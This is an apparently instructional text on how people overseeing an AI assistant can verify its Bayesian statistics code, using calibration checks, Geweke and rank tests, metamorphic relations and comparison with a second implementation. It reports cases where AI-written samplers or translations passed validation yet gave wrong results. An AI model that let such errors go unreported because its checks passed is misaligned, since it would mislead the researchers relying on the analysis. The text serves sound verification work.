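The errors in the prediction part were harder to detect. Its first version left the intercept, the baseline term of a regression, out of the likelihood. The program therefore returned the intercept's prior, so the intercept's ranks could not reveal the error. With 20 simulations, the other parameters looked only slightly suspicious, but the joint likelihood failed clearly. The next version included the intercept but accidentally gave it two priors, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, which together act as a single prior with a standard deviation of 0.89. This time the intercept's ranks raised suspicion after only ten simulations.

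Some simulated datasets are hard to fit even with a correct program. When the two subspecies had nearly the same average count, the sampler often produced divergences. Of 200 fits of the combined model, 51 had divergences. Modrák then discarded any simulated dataset whose variance was less than 1.8 times its mean, since such data hardly look like a mixture. Only one of the next 200 fits had a divergence.

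Discarding simulations is valid if the rule depends only on the data, because the true value is still a draw from the posterior for each dataset that remains. A rule based on the true parameter values would break this property and make correct programs fail. The check also does not test the program on the kind of dataset that was discarded, so the overseer must confirm that the rule would have kept the real data.

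The simulations can also help plan a study. With 50 sites, the 90% interval for the effect of one site feature excluded zero in only 51% of the simulations. A researcher who needs to know the direction of that effect should probably collect more data.

### The number of refits

SBC takes a lot of computation because every simulated dataset needs its own fit. If one fit takes a minute, 1,000 fits take about 17 hours one after another. The fits don't depend on each other, so 100 processors can finish them in about 10 minutes. Talts and colleagues used 10,000 simulated datasets for most of their examples, and no example took more than a few hours on a computing cluster.

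An overseer rarely needs that many simulations to find a serious bug, as Modrák's examples with 10 and 20 show. Small errors take much more computation to find. Cutting the number of posterior draws saves little time, because most MCMC algorithms spend much of their time in a warm-up phase, and checking convergence already takes the equivalent of at least 100 independent draws. For a fixed computing budget, Modrák and colleagues suggest running roughly as many simulations as there are posterior draws per fit.

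Software packages automate much of the routine work. Modrák and colleagues provide one for R. ArviZ's *Simulation-based calibration checking* describes simuk, a Python package that takes an existing PyMC model and runs the simulations.

### Simulating near the observed data

Analysts often choose wide priors to avoid ruling out plausible values. Simulating from a wide prior can produce datasets that look nothing like the real one, and a sampler may work well on most of them and fail on the real one, or the reverse. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior SBC*, propose simulating near the observed data instead:

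1. Fit the model to the observed data and draw a "true" value from the posterior.
2. Simulate a new dataset from that value.
3. Fit the model to the observed and new data together.
4. Record the rank of the "true" value among the new posterior draws, and repeat steps 1 to 4 with other draws.

The ranks should again be uniform, because the first posterior acts as the prior for the new data. The fit in step 3 must include the observed data as well as the new data. In the normal example, if the real observation is 3, the posterior mean is 1.5, and the "true" values and the new observations both average 1.5. A fit to the new observation alone would start from the original prior, and its posterior mean would average 0.75, so a correct program would look biased. Cai and colleagues work through this problem for the same model. A fit to both observations has a posterior mean of $(3 + y)/3$, which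 averages 1.5. The program that reports the variance as the standard deviation still fails, since its 95% intervals again cover only 83% of the "true" values.

Säilynoja and colleagues show the benefit of posterior SBC on a hierarchical model with 50 groups of five observations. They compared the direct form of the group effects, `theta ~ normal(mu, tau)`, with the equivalent form rewritten with `z`. Ordinary SBC with 500 simulations showed no problem with either. They then ran posterior SBC, also with 500 simulations, on two datasets. When the groups differed widely and the measurements were precise, only the direct form worked. When the groups were nearly alike and the measurements were noisy, the direct form often overestimated the spread between groups. Ordinary SBC missed these problems because such datasets were too rare under the prior to affect the overall histogram. Stan's diagnostics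 also gave warnings in these cases, but they did not show which parameters were wrong or in which direction.

Posterior SBC can also find no problem in a program that ordinary SBC would flag, as happened near the historical data for a model of hare and lynx populations. It was faster too, because simulating from the prior can produce unrealistic datasets, which are often slow to fit. Running 250 simulations from the prior took 6.5 hours, while 500 from the posterior took 2.5 hours.

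Whether this method catches an error still depends on the test quantity. A program that always returns the prior will do so in both step 1 and step 3, so the parameter ranks will be uniform. The overseer should therefore include the joint likelihood as a test quantity here too.

### Errors that the simulations share

If the generator and the fitting program contain the same mistake, the ranks are still uniform. Suppose a user asks for measurement noise with a variance of 4, and the assistant writes `normal(theta, 4)` in the model, which sets the standard deviation to 4, and uses the same standard deviation in the generator. The program will pass SBC because it correctly fits the data that the generator produces. But the real noise has a standard deviation of 2, so with the standard normal prior and a real observation of 5, the program will give a posterior mean of 0.29 instead of 1.

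A data generator written independently of the analysis program is less likely to share its mistakes. *Transforming Probabilistic Programs for Model Checking* (Bernstein, Vákár and Wing, 2020) instead derives the generator automatically from the Stan program. This removes the risk of a faulty handwritten generator and works well for testing whether the sampler returns the program's posterior. It can't show whether the program encodes the intended model, because the generator inherits any mistake in the program.

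SBC also misses a model that is coherent but wrong for the data. A Poisson model can pass even if the real counts are over-dispersed, because ordinary SBC never uses them. Posterior SBC uses the real counts, but its ranks are still uniform because the rule for updating a posterior holds whether or not the model fits the data well. Säilynoja and colleagues see this as an advantage because analysts can test the computation even when the model is misspecified. They expect analysts to check the model itself separately.

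## Tests for samplers that the AI wrote itself

When an assistant writes a Stan program, Stan supplies the sampling algorithm. Some models need a custom sampler, for instance because they have discrete parameters, which Stan supports only to a limited extent. An assistant writing one can make algebraic mistakes in the update rules, so that the draws come from a slightly wrong distribution. Grosse and David Duvenaud warn that such mistakes are easy to overlook, because methods designed for noisy data can partly compensate for them and still make sensible predictions. SBC can find these errors, but it requires many full fits. Other tests need less computation because they examine one update at a time or run the chain for only a few steps.

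### Checking each update against the joint density

A Gibbs sampler is an MCMC algorithm that updates one parameter (or group of parameters) at a time by drawing it from its conditional distribution given the data and the current values of the other parameters. The programmer usually derives these distributions by hand.

Suppose that $n$ readings $y_i$ come from a normal distribution with unknown mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. The prior for $\mu$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The prior for $v$ is an inverse gamma distribution, a common choice for variances, with shape 3 and scale 2. Its density is proportional to $v^{-4}e^{-2/v}$ and its mean is 1. The sampler alternates between two draws:

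$$\mu \sim \text{Normal}\!\left(\text{mean } \frac{\sum y_i}{n+v},\ \text{variance } \frac{v}{n+v}\right), \qquad v \sim \text{InvGamma}\!\left(3+\frac{n}{2},\ 2+0.5\,S\right),$$

where $S=\sum (y_i-\mu)^2$.

Let $x$ be the parameter being updated and $z$ everything else, including the data. The conditional density is $p(x \mid z) = p(x,z)/p(z)$, and $p(z)$ doesn't depend on $x$, so it cancels when the density at one value is divided by the density at another:

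$$\frac{p(x' \mid z)}{p(x \mid z)} = \frac{p(x', z)}{p(x, z)}.$$

To use this identity as a test, the overseer needs one function for the joint density and one for each conditional density. The overseer picks random values for $x$, $x'$ and $z$, and checks that the logarithms of the two ratios agree to about ten decimal places.

For example, if the readings are −1, 0, 2 and 3 and $\mu = 1$, then $S = 10$. As a function of $v$, the joint density is proportional to $v^{-6}e^{-7/v}$, and its value at $v=2$ is 0.517 times its value at $v=1$. If the assistant types 0.51 instead of 0.5 in the update for $v$, the same ratio computed from the conditional density is 0.544, so the test fails.

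A simulation test would need about 15,000 draws to detect the same typo at three standard errors, because the faulty update draws values of $v$ that average 1.775 instead of 1.75. The identity needs only one evaluation, and a correct update can't fail it by chance. Each update has its own test, so a failure also shows which update is wrong. When Grosse and Duvenaud planted this typo in a Gibbs sampler that sorts data into clusters, only the test for the affected update failed.

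The test compares two pieces of code, so it misses any mistake they share, such as a wrong prior. The joint density is easier to check by reading because it follows the model line by line. The test also doesn't check the random draws. If the code computes the right density but passes a variance to a random-number function that expects a standard deviation, the identity still holds. Grosse and Duvenaud therefore also compare the average and spread of many draws with their known values. Randomly chosen test values may also miss special cases. Grosse and Duvenaud's sampler has separate code for empty clusters, so a thorough test should include one.

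Developers already use exact comparisons of this kind on AI-written code. *Alchemize* (Bob Carpenter, 2026) describes a tool that has a language model translate PyMC models into lower-level code and revise the code until its log densities and their gradients match those of the original model.

### The Geweke test

Even if every conditional density is right, the sampler may combine the updates wrongly, for example by using an outdated value of another parameter. The Geweke test, which John Geweke introduced in *Getting it right* (2004), runs the whole sampler. It compares two ways of drawing parameters and data together:

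- In the direct method, the overseer draws the parameters from the prior, simulates a dataset from them, and repeats this independently many times.
- In the alternating method, the overseer starts with one such pair, then repeatedly updates the parameters with the sampler and simulates a new dataset from the updated parameters.

A correct update leaves the posterior unchanged, and simulating new data leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Every pair from the alternating method therefore has the same distribution as a direct pair, so any test quantity, such as $v$ or the largest reading, should have the same distribution under both methods. Geweke used the test to find and correct errors in two published articles.

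The alternating method can amplify small errors. With 0.51 in place of 0.5, the sampler makes the variance about 2% too large. The next dataset is then too spread out, which makes the next variance about 4% too large, and so on. In Grosse and Duvenaud's demonstration, the variance soon exploded.

In the example with $n$ readings, the prior limits this growth. The average of $v$ after each round depends on its average $\bar v$ in the round before:

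$$\bar v_{\text{new}} = \frac{2 + 0.51\,n\,\bar v}{2 + 0.5\,n}.$$

The average should be 1, but for $n$ below 200 it settles at $1/(1-0.005n)$. With 4 readings it is 2% too high, with 100 it is twice the correct value, and with 200 or more it grows without limit. In an ordinary analysis of 100 readings, the same typo would move the estimate of $v$ by only about 0.14 posterior standard deviations, which few people would notice.

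Amplification also makes the bug hard to locate. The inflated variance changes the simulated data, which then affect every other parameter, so several test quantities may fail at once. Grosse and Duvenaud write that after a failure the programmer can only keep looking through the code. They advise getting all the tests of individual updates to pass first.

The results can be hard to judge because each pair in the alternating sequence depends on the one before. In the example with 100 readings, 1,000 rounds of a correct sampler estimate the average of $v$ about as precisely as 20 independent draws. Geweke's formal tests must allow for this dependence. *Identification and Bayesian Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2024) reports such tests for its own sampler and finds no significant differences. Grosse and Duvenaud instead plot the two distributions against each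 other, and rerun the test with more rounds or fewer data points if the plot is unclear. Using fewer data points makes successive pairs less dependent, but in the variance example it also weakens the amplification.

### Tests with a known false-alarm rate

*Unit Testing for MCMC and other Monte Carlo Methods* (Gandy and Scott, 2021) presents two tests that avoid the problem of dependent draws. Both start the chain from a parameter value that generated the data, and that value is already an exact draw from the posterior.

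In the exact two-sample test, the overseer draws a true parameter value from the prior, simulates a dataset from it, and runs the sampler for a few steps starting at that value. If the sampler is correct, the end point is another exact draw from the posterior. The overseer repeats this from scratch many times and compares the resulting pairs of parameter value and dataset with pairs drawn without the sampler. Because the runs are independent, a standard statistical test has its stated false-alarm rate.

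The exact rank test looks at where the true value falls within a short chain:

1. Choose a position $M$ at random from 1 to $L$, the length of the chain.
2. Draw a true value from the prior and simulate a dataset from it.
3. Put the true value at position $M$. Run the sampler from there to fill the later positions, then run it again from the true value to fill the earlier ones.
4. Record the rank of the true value among all $L$ values.

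Over many repetitions, the ranks of the true value should be uniform. Its position in the chain has to be random because neighbouring values resemble each other. Suppose a chain of three values moves in small steps that are equally likely to go up or down. The first value has the middle rank a quarter of the time, the second half of the time, and the third a quarter of the time. If the true value always came first, it would have the middle rank too rarely, and a correct sampler would fail the test. With a random position, the probability is the average of the three, which is one third.

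Unlike SBC, this test doesn't require thinning the chain until its draws are nearly independent. However, the sampler must be reversible, meaning that in the long run it moves from any value A to any value B as often as from B to A. Most standard updates are reversible, but a Gibbs sampler that updates its parameters in a fixed order usually isn't. For such a sampler, the overseer can test each update separately.

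Gandy and Scott compared these tests with Geweke's on a model in which two parameters are almost perfectly correlated, so the sampler moves slowly. They set each test to flag 1% of correct samplers and ran it 10,000 times:

| Sampler | Exact two-sample test | Exact rank test | Geweke test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, random update order | 0.7% | 0.8% | 52% |
| Correct, fixed update order | 0.9% | 77% | 44% |
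| Sign error in the conditional means | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Standard deviations in place of variances | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Draws from only one side of the mean | 0.6% | 100% | 52% |

The Geweke test flagged about half of the correct samplers, so its 52% flag rate for the one-sided draws is no evidence that it detected the fault. That faulty sampler drew from only the left or right half of each conditional distribution, chosen at random. The errors cancelled across datasets, so both tests that check the overall distribution missed them. The rank test detected them because it compares values within the same dataset.

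The choice of test quantity mattered here, as it does in SBC. In the two-sample test, only the likelihood of the data exposed the confusion between variances and standard deviations. Quantities based on the parameters alone flagged the faulty sampler no more often than they flagged a correct one.

The Geweke test was better at detecting a slightly wrong prior. When the sampler used a prior mean of 10 instead of 0, the test flagged the error 91% of the time, compared with 1% to 2% for the exact tests, but it also flagged 10% of correct samplers. The wrong prior barely affects any single posterior, but its effect builds up over many rounds. When Gandy and Scott changed their own tests to simulate new data during each run and ran them for much longer, those tests also caught the error at least 97% of the time. With the same computing time, the Geweke test always caught it, and its false-alarm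 rate fell to the intended level.

### Repeating a test without accumulating false alarms

Programmers usually rerun their tests after every change to the code. If an assistant revises a sampler ten times and runs 20 tests after each revision, a 1% false-alarm rate per test gives an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. The assistant might then try to repair code that was already correct.

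Gandy and Scott reduce this risk by running more simulations only when a result is doubtful. With their default settings, the procedure has up to seven rounds. In the first, it flags the sampler if the p-value is below about 0.0000014 and passes it if the p-value is above about 0.15. A p-value in between leads to another round, with four times as many fresh simulations as the first. The threshold for failure rises each round, reaching about 0.15 in the last.

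A correct sampler has roughly a 15% chance of going on from each round to the next. With each round, the failure threshold rises by the same factor as the chance of reaching that round falls, so every round adds about the same risk of a false alarm. Over seven rounds, the total risk is at most 1 in 100,000. In the example of 200 tests, the chance of any false alarm falls from 87% to 0.2%. The extra rounds increase the expected computation for a correct sampler by about 69%.

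The repeated rounds also detect more errors. Gandy and Scott tested whether 10,000 draws came from a standard normal distribution when their true mean was 0.05. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a single test detected the difference 42% of the time. The seven-round procedure detected it 98% of the time, with the same expected computation for a correct sampler.

### Errors in published algorithms

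An assistant can also copy a published algorithm faithfully and reproduce its mistakes. In 1999, Christophe Andrieu and Arnaud Doucet published a sampler for working out how many sine waves make up a noisy signal. One of its acceptance formulas lacked a factor of $k+1$, where $k$ is the current number of waves, and at least nine later studies used the same formula. In 2013, other researchers proved the formula wrong. The error has the same effect as changing the prior. If the intended prior has a mean of 3 waves, the faulty sampler behaves as if the mean were about 1.5, so it favours too few waves. Both of Gandy and Scott's tests flagged the faulty sampler in the first round, and neither flagged the corrected version.

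A similar test revealed a problem with a widely used sampler for the G-Wishart distribution, a common prior in models of networks of related variables. The sampler's 2013 paper included no proper proof that it worked. Tjelmeland and Kvaløy (2025), in *An MCMC hypothesis test to check a claimed sampler*, took draws from it and ran a separate, trusted MCMC algorithm for a fixed number of steps from each one. If the original draws are correct, the start and end of each run are statistically interchangeable, so randomly swapping them should make no difference. The test clearly showed that the sampler doesn't produce the intended distribution. The same test found no problem with another sampler that is known to be exact for some of these distributions.

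None of these tests shows whether a sampler explores the posterior quickly enough to be useful. Grosse and colleagues' method for putting upper and lower bounds on the marginal likelihood can help. On simulated data, the gap between the bounds also gives an upper limit on how far the sampler's draws can be from the true posterior.

### AI4BayesCode

Zou and colleagues built validation into AI4BayesCode, their system for writing samplers. Before writing any code, the system asks the user to supply missing priors and clear up ambiguities. It then asks the user to confirm the model's formulas, a diagram of how its parts depend on each other, and a summary table.

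In their example, a user asks for a regression in which many coefficients are exactly zero and the rest follow a Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked at zero. The system asks whether to include an intercept and which priors to use. Its summary gives one distribution the parameter $1/(2b^2)$ and labels it as a rate. With $b=1$, code that used this number as the mean instead would make the Laplace distribution half as wide as intended.

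Once the code compiles, the system runs 26 semantic checks for mistakes such as updating parameters in the wrong order, never updating a parameter, or leaving out an intercept. It then runs the sampler on a simulated dataset, compares two chains using convergence diagnostics, and checks whether the fitted model can reproduce basic features of the data. If any stage fails, the language model revises the code and tries again, up to a set limit.

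In the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a sampler for each of 136 benchmark models, and all of them passed validation within five attempts. Zou and colleagues then simulated 100 datasets per model and compared the AI-written sampler with a reference sampler, such as a Stan program, for the 133 models that had one. They treated the two samplers' draws as two chains and calculated $\hat R$. The median $\hat R$ over the datasets was at most 1.01 for 132 models and 1.04 for the remaining model, which infers the structure of a network.

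This is good evidence against large errors, but small ones could go undetected. Two chains can differ by about a quarter of a posterior standard deviation before $\hat R$ reaches 1.01. In an analysis of 100 readings, the 0.51 typo would raise $\hat R$ only to about 1.003.

The second experiment tested whether the results depended on a lucky attempt. The system wrote five samplers for each of 16 models. All 80 passed validation, and they agreed closely with the references where these existed. Zou and colleagues also tried ten models from papers published after the language model's training data ended. The system produced validated samplers for all ten, which makes it less likely that the system was recalling existing code.

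### Whether a failed check meant a wrong posterior

In the third experiment, Zou and colleagues used the same 16 models but applied the semantic and runtime checks only after the system had written the code. Of the 80 samplers, 43 passed the semantic checks, and 28 of those also passed the runtime checks. All 28 agreed closely with the reference samplers.

Zou and colleagues never compared the other 52 with the reference posteriors, so some may have been correct. Some semantic checks concern style or compatibility with the rest of the system. One requires a comment explaining why the code uses a Gibbs update, and another requires an efficient way of calculating gradients. A sampler can fail either check and still return the right posterior. Runtime failures are more worrying, but they can come from a correct sampler that moves too slowly, or from a model whose parameters the data can't determine.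 The experiment therefore shows how often unchecked samplers failed to meet the system's standards, but they may have been wrong much less often.

Samplers that Opus 4.7 wrote without AI4BayesCode give clearer evidence of wrong posteriors. Opus 4.7 was told to stop as soon as the code compiled. It never produced a working sampler for 2 of the 136 models, and for 23 others the $\hat R$ against the reference was at least 1.01. Some of these failures would have been easy to notice. For one neural network model, 20,000 draws were equivalent to only about 4 independent ones. But for a hierarchical model of learning in dogs, the draws were equivalent to about 1,500 independent ones, which would not have raised suspicion, yet the 95% intervals contained the true values only 36% of the time, compared with 94% for the reference sampler. The newer Claude Opus 5 got this model right, and only 7 of its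 samplers had an $\hat R$ of at least 1.01.

Zou and colleagues warn that their validation can also miss silent errors. A possible case comes from their tests of another coding agent, Codex running GPT-5.5. Its sampler for a model of count data passed validation and had a median $\hat R$ of 1.001 against the reference, but its 95% intervals contained the true values only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the reference. The median $\hat R$ can be close to 1 even if the sampler fails on a minority of datasets. A sampler that matched the reference on 84 datasets and failed completely on the other 16 would produce about the same figures.

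The AI4BayesCode paper recommends the system for exploratory work and advises checking its samplers further before using them to confirm a result. The system's published checklists don't include the ratio identity, the Geweke test or the exact rank test, so an overseer could add these. The ratio identity would be especially useful for Gibbs updates, which the system avoids where possible because a language model can make hard-to-detect mistakes when deriving the conditional distributions.

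## Metamorphic tests and comparison with a second implementation

Most sampler tests need simulated data or separate code for the joint density. A metamorphic test works on real data and needs only a program that the overseer can run twice. The overseer runs the analysis on a source input, changes that input in a known way to make a follow-up input, and runs the analysis again. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the two outputs must compare if the program is correct. For example, they might have to be equal, differ by a known factor, or differ in a known direction.

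*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces metamorphic testing to a 1998 technical report by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with the sine function. A tester who doesn't know the value of sin(12) can still check whether a program returns the same number for sin(12) and sin(π − 12). *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition for correctness, so a violation reveals a fault even if nobody knows which output is wrong. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), researchers brought the method to machine learning in 2008, using changes such as permuting the data or multiplying them by a constant.

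### Relations for a Bayesian analysis

Most relations hold only under certain conditions, which the overseer must confirm before trusting a failure.

Reordering the data should leave the posterior unchanged if the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Suppose a loop in the program for the 7-in-10 data stops one trial early. If the last trial failed, the program returns Beta(9,4), with mean 0.692. After a reordering that puts a success last, it returns Beta(8,5), with mean 0.615. The relation doesn't apply to a time series in which each value depends on the one before. In a regression, each outcome must be reordered together with its predictors.

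Relabelling groups should change only the names in the output. An assistant's program might print group effects in the order of the data beside group names in alphabetical order. Renaming the groups so that their alphabetical order changes then attaches the effects to different groups, which exposes the mistake. This check requires a prior that treats all the groups alike, but many regressions take the first group as a baseline and put a prior on each other group's difference from it. If those priors are independent with standard deviation 1, the difference between two non-baseline groups has a prior standard deviation of 1.41. If relabelling makes one of those two groups the baseline, the standard deviation falls to 1, so the posterior changes even though the program is correct.

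Changing the units of the data should change the estimates by the same factor. Checking this can catch code that confuses a variance with a standard deviation, which normalization checks miss. In the earlier example, a program that passed `sigma**2` as the standard deviation estimated `sigma` as 2 when the true value was 4. Converting the data from metres to centimetres raises the true value by a factor of 100, to 400, but raises the program's estimate by a factor of only 10, to 20. The overseer must convert everything that has units, including the priors. For example, a `normal(0, 10)` prior in metres becomes `normal(0, 1000)` in centimetres.

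Densities change with the units too. A density per centimetre is a hundredth of the density per metre, so the log marginal likelihood should fall by 4.6 for each observation, or by 115 for 25 observations. A Bayes factor between two models of the same data should stay the same.

Reparameterizing a model should not change the posterior for any quantity, provided the new version includes the Jacobian where one is needed. The program for the 7-in-10 data could sample the log-odds of success instead of the success rate $\theta$. If it kept the Beta(2,2) prior on $\theta$ but left out the Jacobian, it would return Beta(8,4) for $\theta$, with mean 0.667 instead of 0.643. With hierarchical models, a disagreement between the direct form and the form rewritten with `z` may instead mean that the sampler didn't mix in one of them.

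Removing the likelihood should make the program return the prior. The overseer can usually read the prior from the specification, so this is close to a test with a known answer. A program that omits the Beta(2,2) prior returns a uniform distribution. Its mean is also 0.5, but its standard deviation is 0.289 instead of 0.224, so the overseer must compare the spread as well as the mean. A single run of this test would have exposed Modrák's intercept with two priors, because its standard deviation would have been 0.89. The test requires a proper prior, one that integrates to one, because a sampler can't draw from a flat prior over the whole number line.

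Some relations specify only the direction of a change. One more success in independent trials with a common success rate must raise the posterior mean, because the new mean is $\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]/\mathbb{E}[\theta]$, which exceeds $\mathbb{E}[\theta]$ whenever $\theta$ is uncertain. In the running example, the mean rises from 0.643 to 0.667. The program that swaps successes and failures fails the test because its mean falls from 0.357 to 0.333. This relation holds for every prior, unlike the rule that the posterior mean lies between the prior mean and the observed proportion.

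### Updating in batches

Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in batches or all at once, as long as the posterior from each batch becomes the prior for the next. Suppose four of the first five trials succeed. The prior Beta(2,2) then becomes Beta(6,3). The other five trials, with three successes and two failures, give Beta(9,5), the same result as before.

An assistant asked to speed up an analysis might fit the two halves separately and multiply the results. The first half gives Beta(6,3), and the second half, starting again from Beta(2,2), gives Beta(5,4). The product is

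$$\theta^5(1-\theta)^2 \times \theta^4(1-\theta)^3 = \theta^9(1-\theta)^5,$$

which is proportional to the density of Beta(10,6), with mean 0.625. The code has counted the prior twice. Dividing the product by the prior once would correct it.

The relation has two preconditions. The observations must be independent given the parameters, or the likelihood of the second batch must be conditioned on the first. The overseer must also carry over the whole posterior. If the overseer carries over only the mean and standard deviation of each parameter, any correlations between parameters are lost, and a correct program can fail the test.

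The table shows the results of applying four of these relations to faulty programs for the running example. They are for the case where there is no simulation error and the overseer manually enters the first batch's posterior as the new prior.

| Fault | Reorder the trials | Add a success | Remove the data | Compare batches with a single fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps successes and failures | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
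| Leaves out the likelihood | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Uses Beta(1,1) as the prior | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Skips the last trial | Fail | Fails only if the tenth trial failed | Pass | Fail |
| Counts the prior twice | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

### Simulation error in paired runs

Two runs of a correct sampler will differ slightly by chance, so the overseer needs a tolerance. If the runs are independent, with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and Monte Carlo standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$, the gap in standard errors is

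$$z = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}.$$

Each standard error is the posterior standard deviation divided by the square root of the effective sample size. In the running example, an effective sample size of about 1,000 gives each estimate a standard error of 0.004. The standard error of the difference between the two estimates is then $\sqrt{0.004^2 + 0.004^2} \approx 0.0057$, so the gap of 0.018 between 0.643 and 0.625 is about 3.2 standard errors.

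A correct program exceeds 3 standard errors in about 0.3% of comparisons, so 3 is a reasonable threshold. But a program that counts the prior twice would exceed it only about 56% of the time with this many draws, because chance can shrink the observed gap. Doubling the draws to about 2,000 per run raises the detection rate to about 93%.

The overseer can also choose a follow-up input that makes the fault's effect larger. If the code fits ten batches of one trial each, it counts the prior ten times and returns Beta(18,14), with mean 0.5625. The gap is then about 14 standard errors.

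Comparing many parameters raises the problem of repeated tests again. With 20 independent parameters and a threshold of 3, a correct program has about a 5% chance of at least one failure. The formula also assumes that the two runs use different random seeds and that both chains have mixed. The standard error computed from a stuck chain may be far too small.

Jarma and colleagues measured how often such randomness changes whether a test passes. Some of their 17 properties compare runs. For example, one test fits a hierarchical model with and without pooling across groups and checks that the spread of the group estimates changes in the expected order. They ran each of 123 tests 200 times with PyMC's default sampling settings, and only six tests gave both passes and failures. All six involved complex models from a public benchmark. Experts had written the programs, so the result doesn't show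 how the tests perform on AI-written code.

Some metamorphic relations can be checked without simulation error. For example, reordering exchangeable data must not change the log density at any fixed parameter values, apart from rounding, so the overseer can compare two log densities instead of two chains. This tests the coded model but not the sampler.

### Relations that do not hold

A false alarm can also come from a relation that doesn't hold for the model. Suppose an analysis estimates an average length from 25 readings with a known standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the readings average 2 metres. The software's default prior for the average is `normal(0, 10)`, whatever the units. In metres this prior hardly matters, and the posterior mean is 2.00 metres. In centimetres the readings average 200, but the prior has a standard deviation of only 10 centimetres. The prior and the data then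 carry equal weight, and the posterior mean is 100 centimetres, half the previous estimate.

Both runs correctly fit the model they were given, so the failure does not indicate a bug in the code. Rescaling the prior to `normal(0, 1000)` makes the two runs agree. The failure is still a useful warning that the default prior would badly distort an analysis in centimetres.

The choice of summary can cause false alarms too. The most probable value of $\theta$ under Beta(9,5) is 0.667, but on the log-odds scale the most probable value corresponds to $\theta = 0.643$, because the Jacobian changes where the density peaks. A correct reparameterization therefore fails the check if the overseer compares peaks. Comparing means of $\theta$ itself, or quantiles converted to the same scale, avoids the problem.

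Metamorphic relations about ordinary language seldom hold strictly, which matters when an assistant answers in prose. A paraphrase can change the meaning of a question, and two different answers can both be acceptable. Terragni and coworkers ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models and examined 937 violations by hand, of which only about 62% were real faults. Consistency rules for stated probabilities hold more strictly because they follow from probability theory, but the questions must still describe the events precisely.

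### Comparing two implementations

Differential testing runs two implementations of the same analysis on the same input and compares their outputs. It requires a second implementation but no relation between different inputs.

Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems*, used this approach to look for bugs in Stan and two Python systems, Edward and Pyro. Their tool, ProbFuzz, fills the gaps in a model template with random distributions, parameter values and data. It translates the program for each system, runs each version, and checks for crashes, invalid numbers, slow runs and disagreements. If one system differs clearly from the others, the tool reports it as probably faulty.

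In one generated program, every outcome was seven times its predictor, so the slope should have been close to 7. Edward, Pyro and BUGS gave posteriors centred near 7, but Stan's posterior mean was close to 1. Stan also warned that a value was negative where the Beta prior allowed only positive ones. A Stan program can produce this warning when it declares a parameter without the bounds its prior requires, so a disagreement may come from the translation between languages rather than from either system.

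ProbFuzz found 67 previously unknown bugs. Developers had accepted 51 of the fixes by publication, although 30 of those were part of a single change to PyTorch, the library Pyro is built on. Most of the bugs (54) involved data dimensions or the limits of allowed values, and bugs of these kinds often cause crashes or invalid numbers. Only five were accuracy bugs, the kind most likely to produce a silent error.

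The tolerance partly determines which accuracy bugs such a comparison can find. Dutta and colleagues divided the gap between two posterior means by the sum of their absolute values and inspected programs where the result exceeded 0.1. For means of 0.643 and 0.625 the result is 0.014, so code that counted the prior twice would pass. The measure also equals 1 whenever the two means have opposite signs, so two correct runs can look completely different if the true posterior mean is zero. Measuring the gap in standard errors avoids both problems.

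A second implementation can be slow and work only for the model being checked. For a model with one or two parameters, the overseer can multiply the prior by the likelihood at each point on a fine grid and add up the results. ProbFuzz can compare approximate results with those of an exact solver when the program is small. Dutta and colleagues found that small programs could reproduce most of the known bugs reported by users, so it makes sense to start with a reduced version of the analysis.

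### AI-written translations

Comparison is easiest when an assistant translates an existing program, because the original serves as the reference. The Alchemize tool described earlier compares the two programs' log densities and gradients at a set of test points. In one test reported in PyMC Labs' *Transalchemy*, Claude's first version of a 12-parameter hierarchical model had wrong gradients, which one retry fixed. PyMC Labs used the tool to translate all 120 models in posteriordb, a public benchmark collection, from Stan to PyMC.

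Comparing log densities is a much more sensitive check than comparing posterior means. In the running example, the correct log density is 0.648 higher at $\theta = 0.7$ than at $\theta = 0.5$. If the translation used a Beta(1,1) prior, the difference would be 0.823. Evaluating each program at these two points is therefore enough to reveal the mistake, and subtracting the two values cancels any constant that one program drops.

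A commenter on Bob Carpenter's post about the project notes that agreement between two implementations on some inputs can't verify a program in general. For example, if the code treats zero counts separately, comparing results on a dataset without zeros won't test that part. A translation can also reproduce an error in the original, in which case the outputs match but are both wrong.

Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026), in *Kaizen*, show how an AI-written translation can pass the usual tests. They had language models translate scientific programs for graphics processors into a more portable form. They first altered the code in ways that shouldn't affect its results. For example, they added two unused variables to a simulation of nerve cells. The language model correctly removed the variables but also deleted the next line, which counted down the time before a cell could fire again.

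The translated program compiled and gave the same output as the original on several test inputs from the developers. The missing line matters only after a cell has fired, so those inputs probably didn't trigger the error enough to affect the output. Ludwig and colleagues therefore generate many varied inputs and compare the two programs on each. Someone overseeing a Bayesian analysis could similarly include small groups, zero counts and extreme values among the test datasets.

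### Proven relations for optimization models

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses theorems to derive metamorphic relations for AI-written programs that find the best plan under constraints, such as the cheapest way to meet demand with a limited number of trucks. Each number in the problem description has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, and the role determines how changing the number can affect the best plan. Raising a capacity can't make the best plan worse. Making an activity prohibitively expensive must give the same result as forbidding it, as long as a plan without it is possible. If two products have interchangeable roles, swapping all their numbers must leave the best value unchanged.

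Li and Hai prove that a correct program passes every test whose preconditions hold, and their tests flagged none of 326 correct models. They compared their tests with an existing method that cuts a capacity to a thousandth of its value and flags the program if the best value changes by less than 5%. That method flagged 54.9% of the same models. As with the fixed default prior, this method assumes a relation that doesn't always hold. If a correct plan leaves most of a capacity unused, cutting that capacity has little effect.

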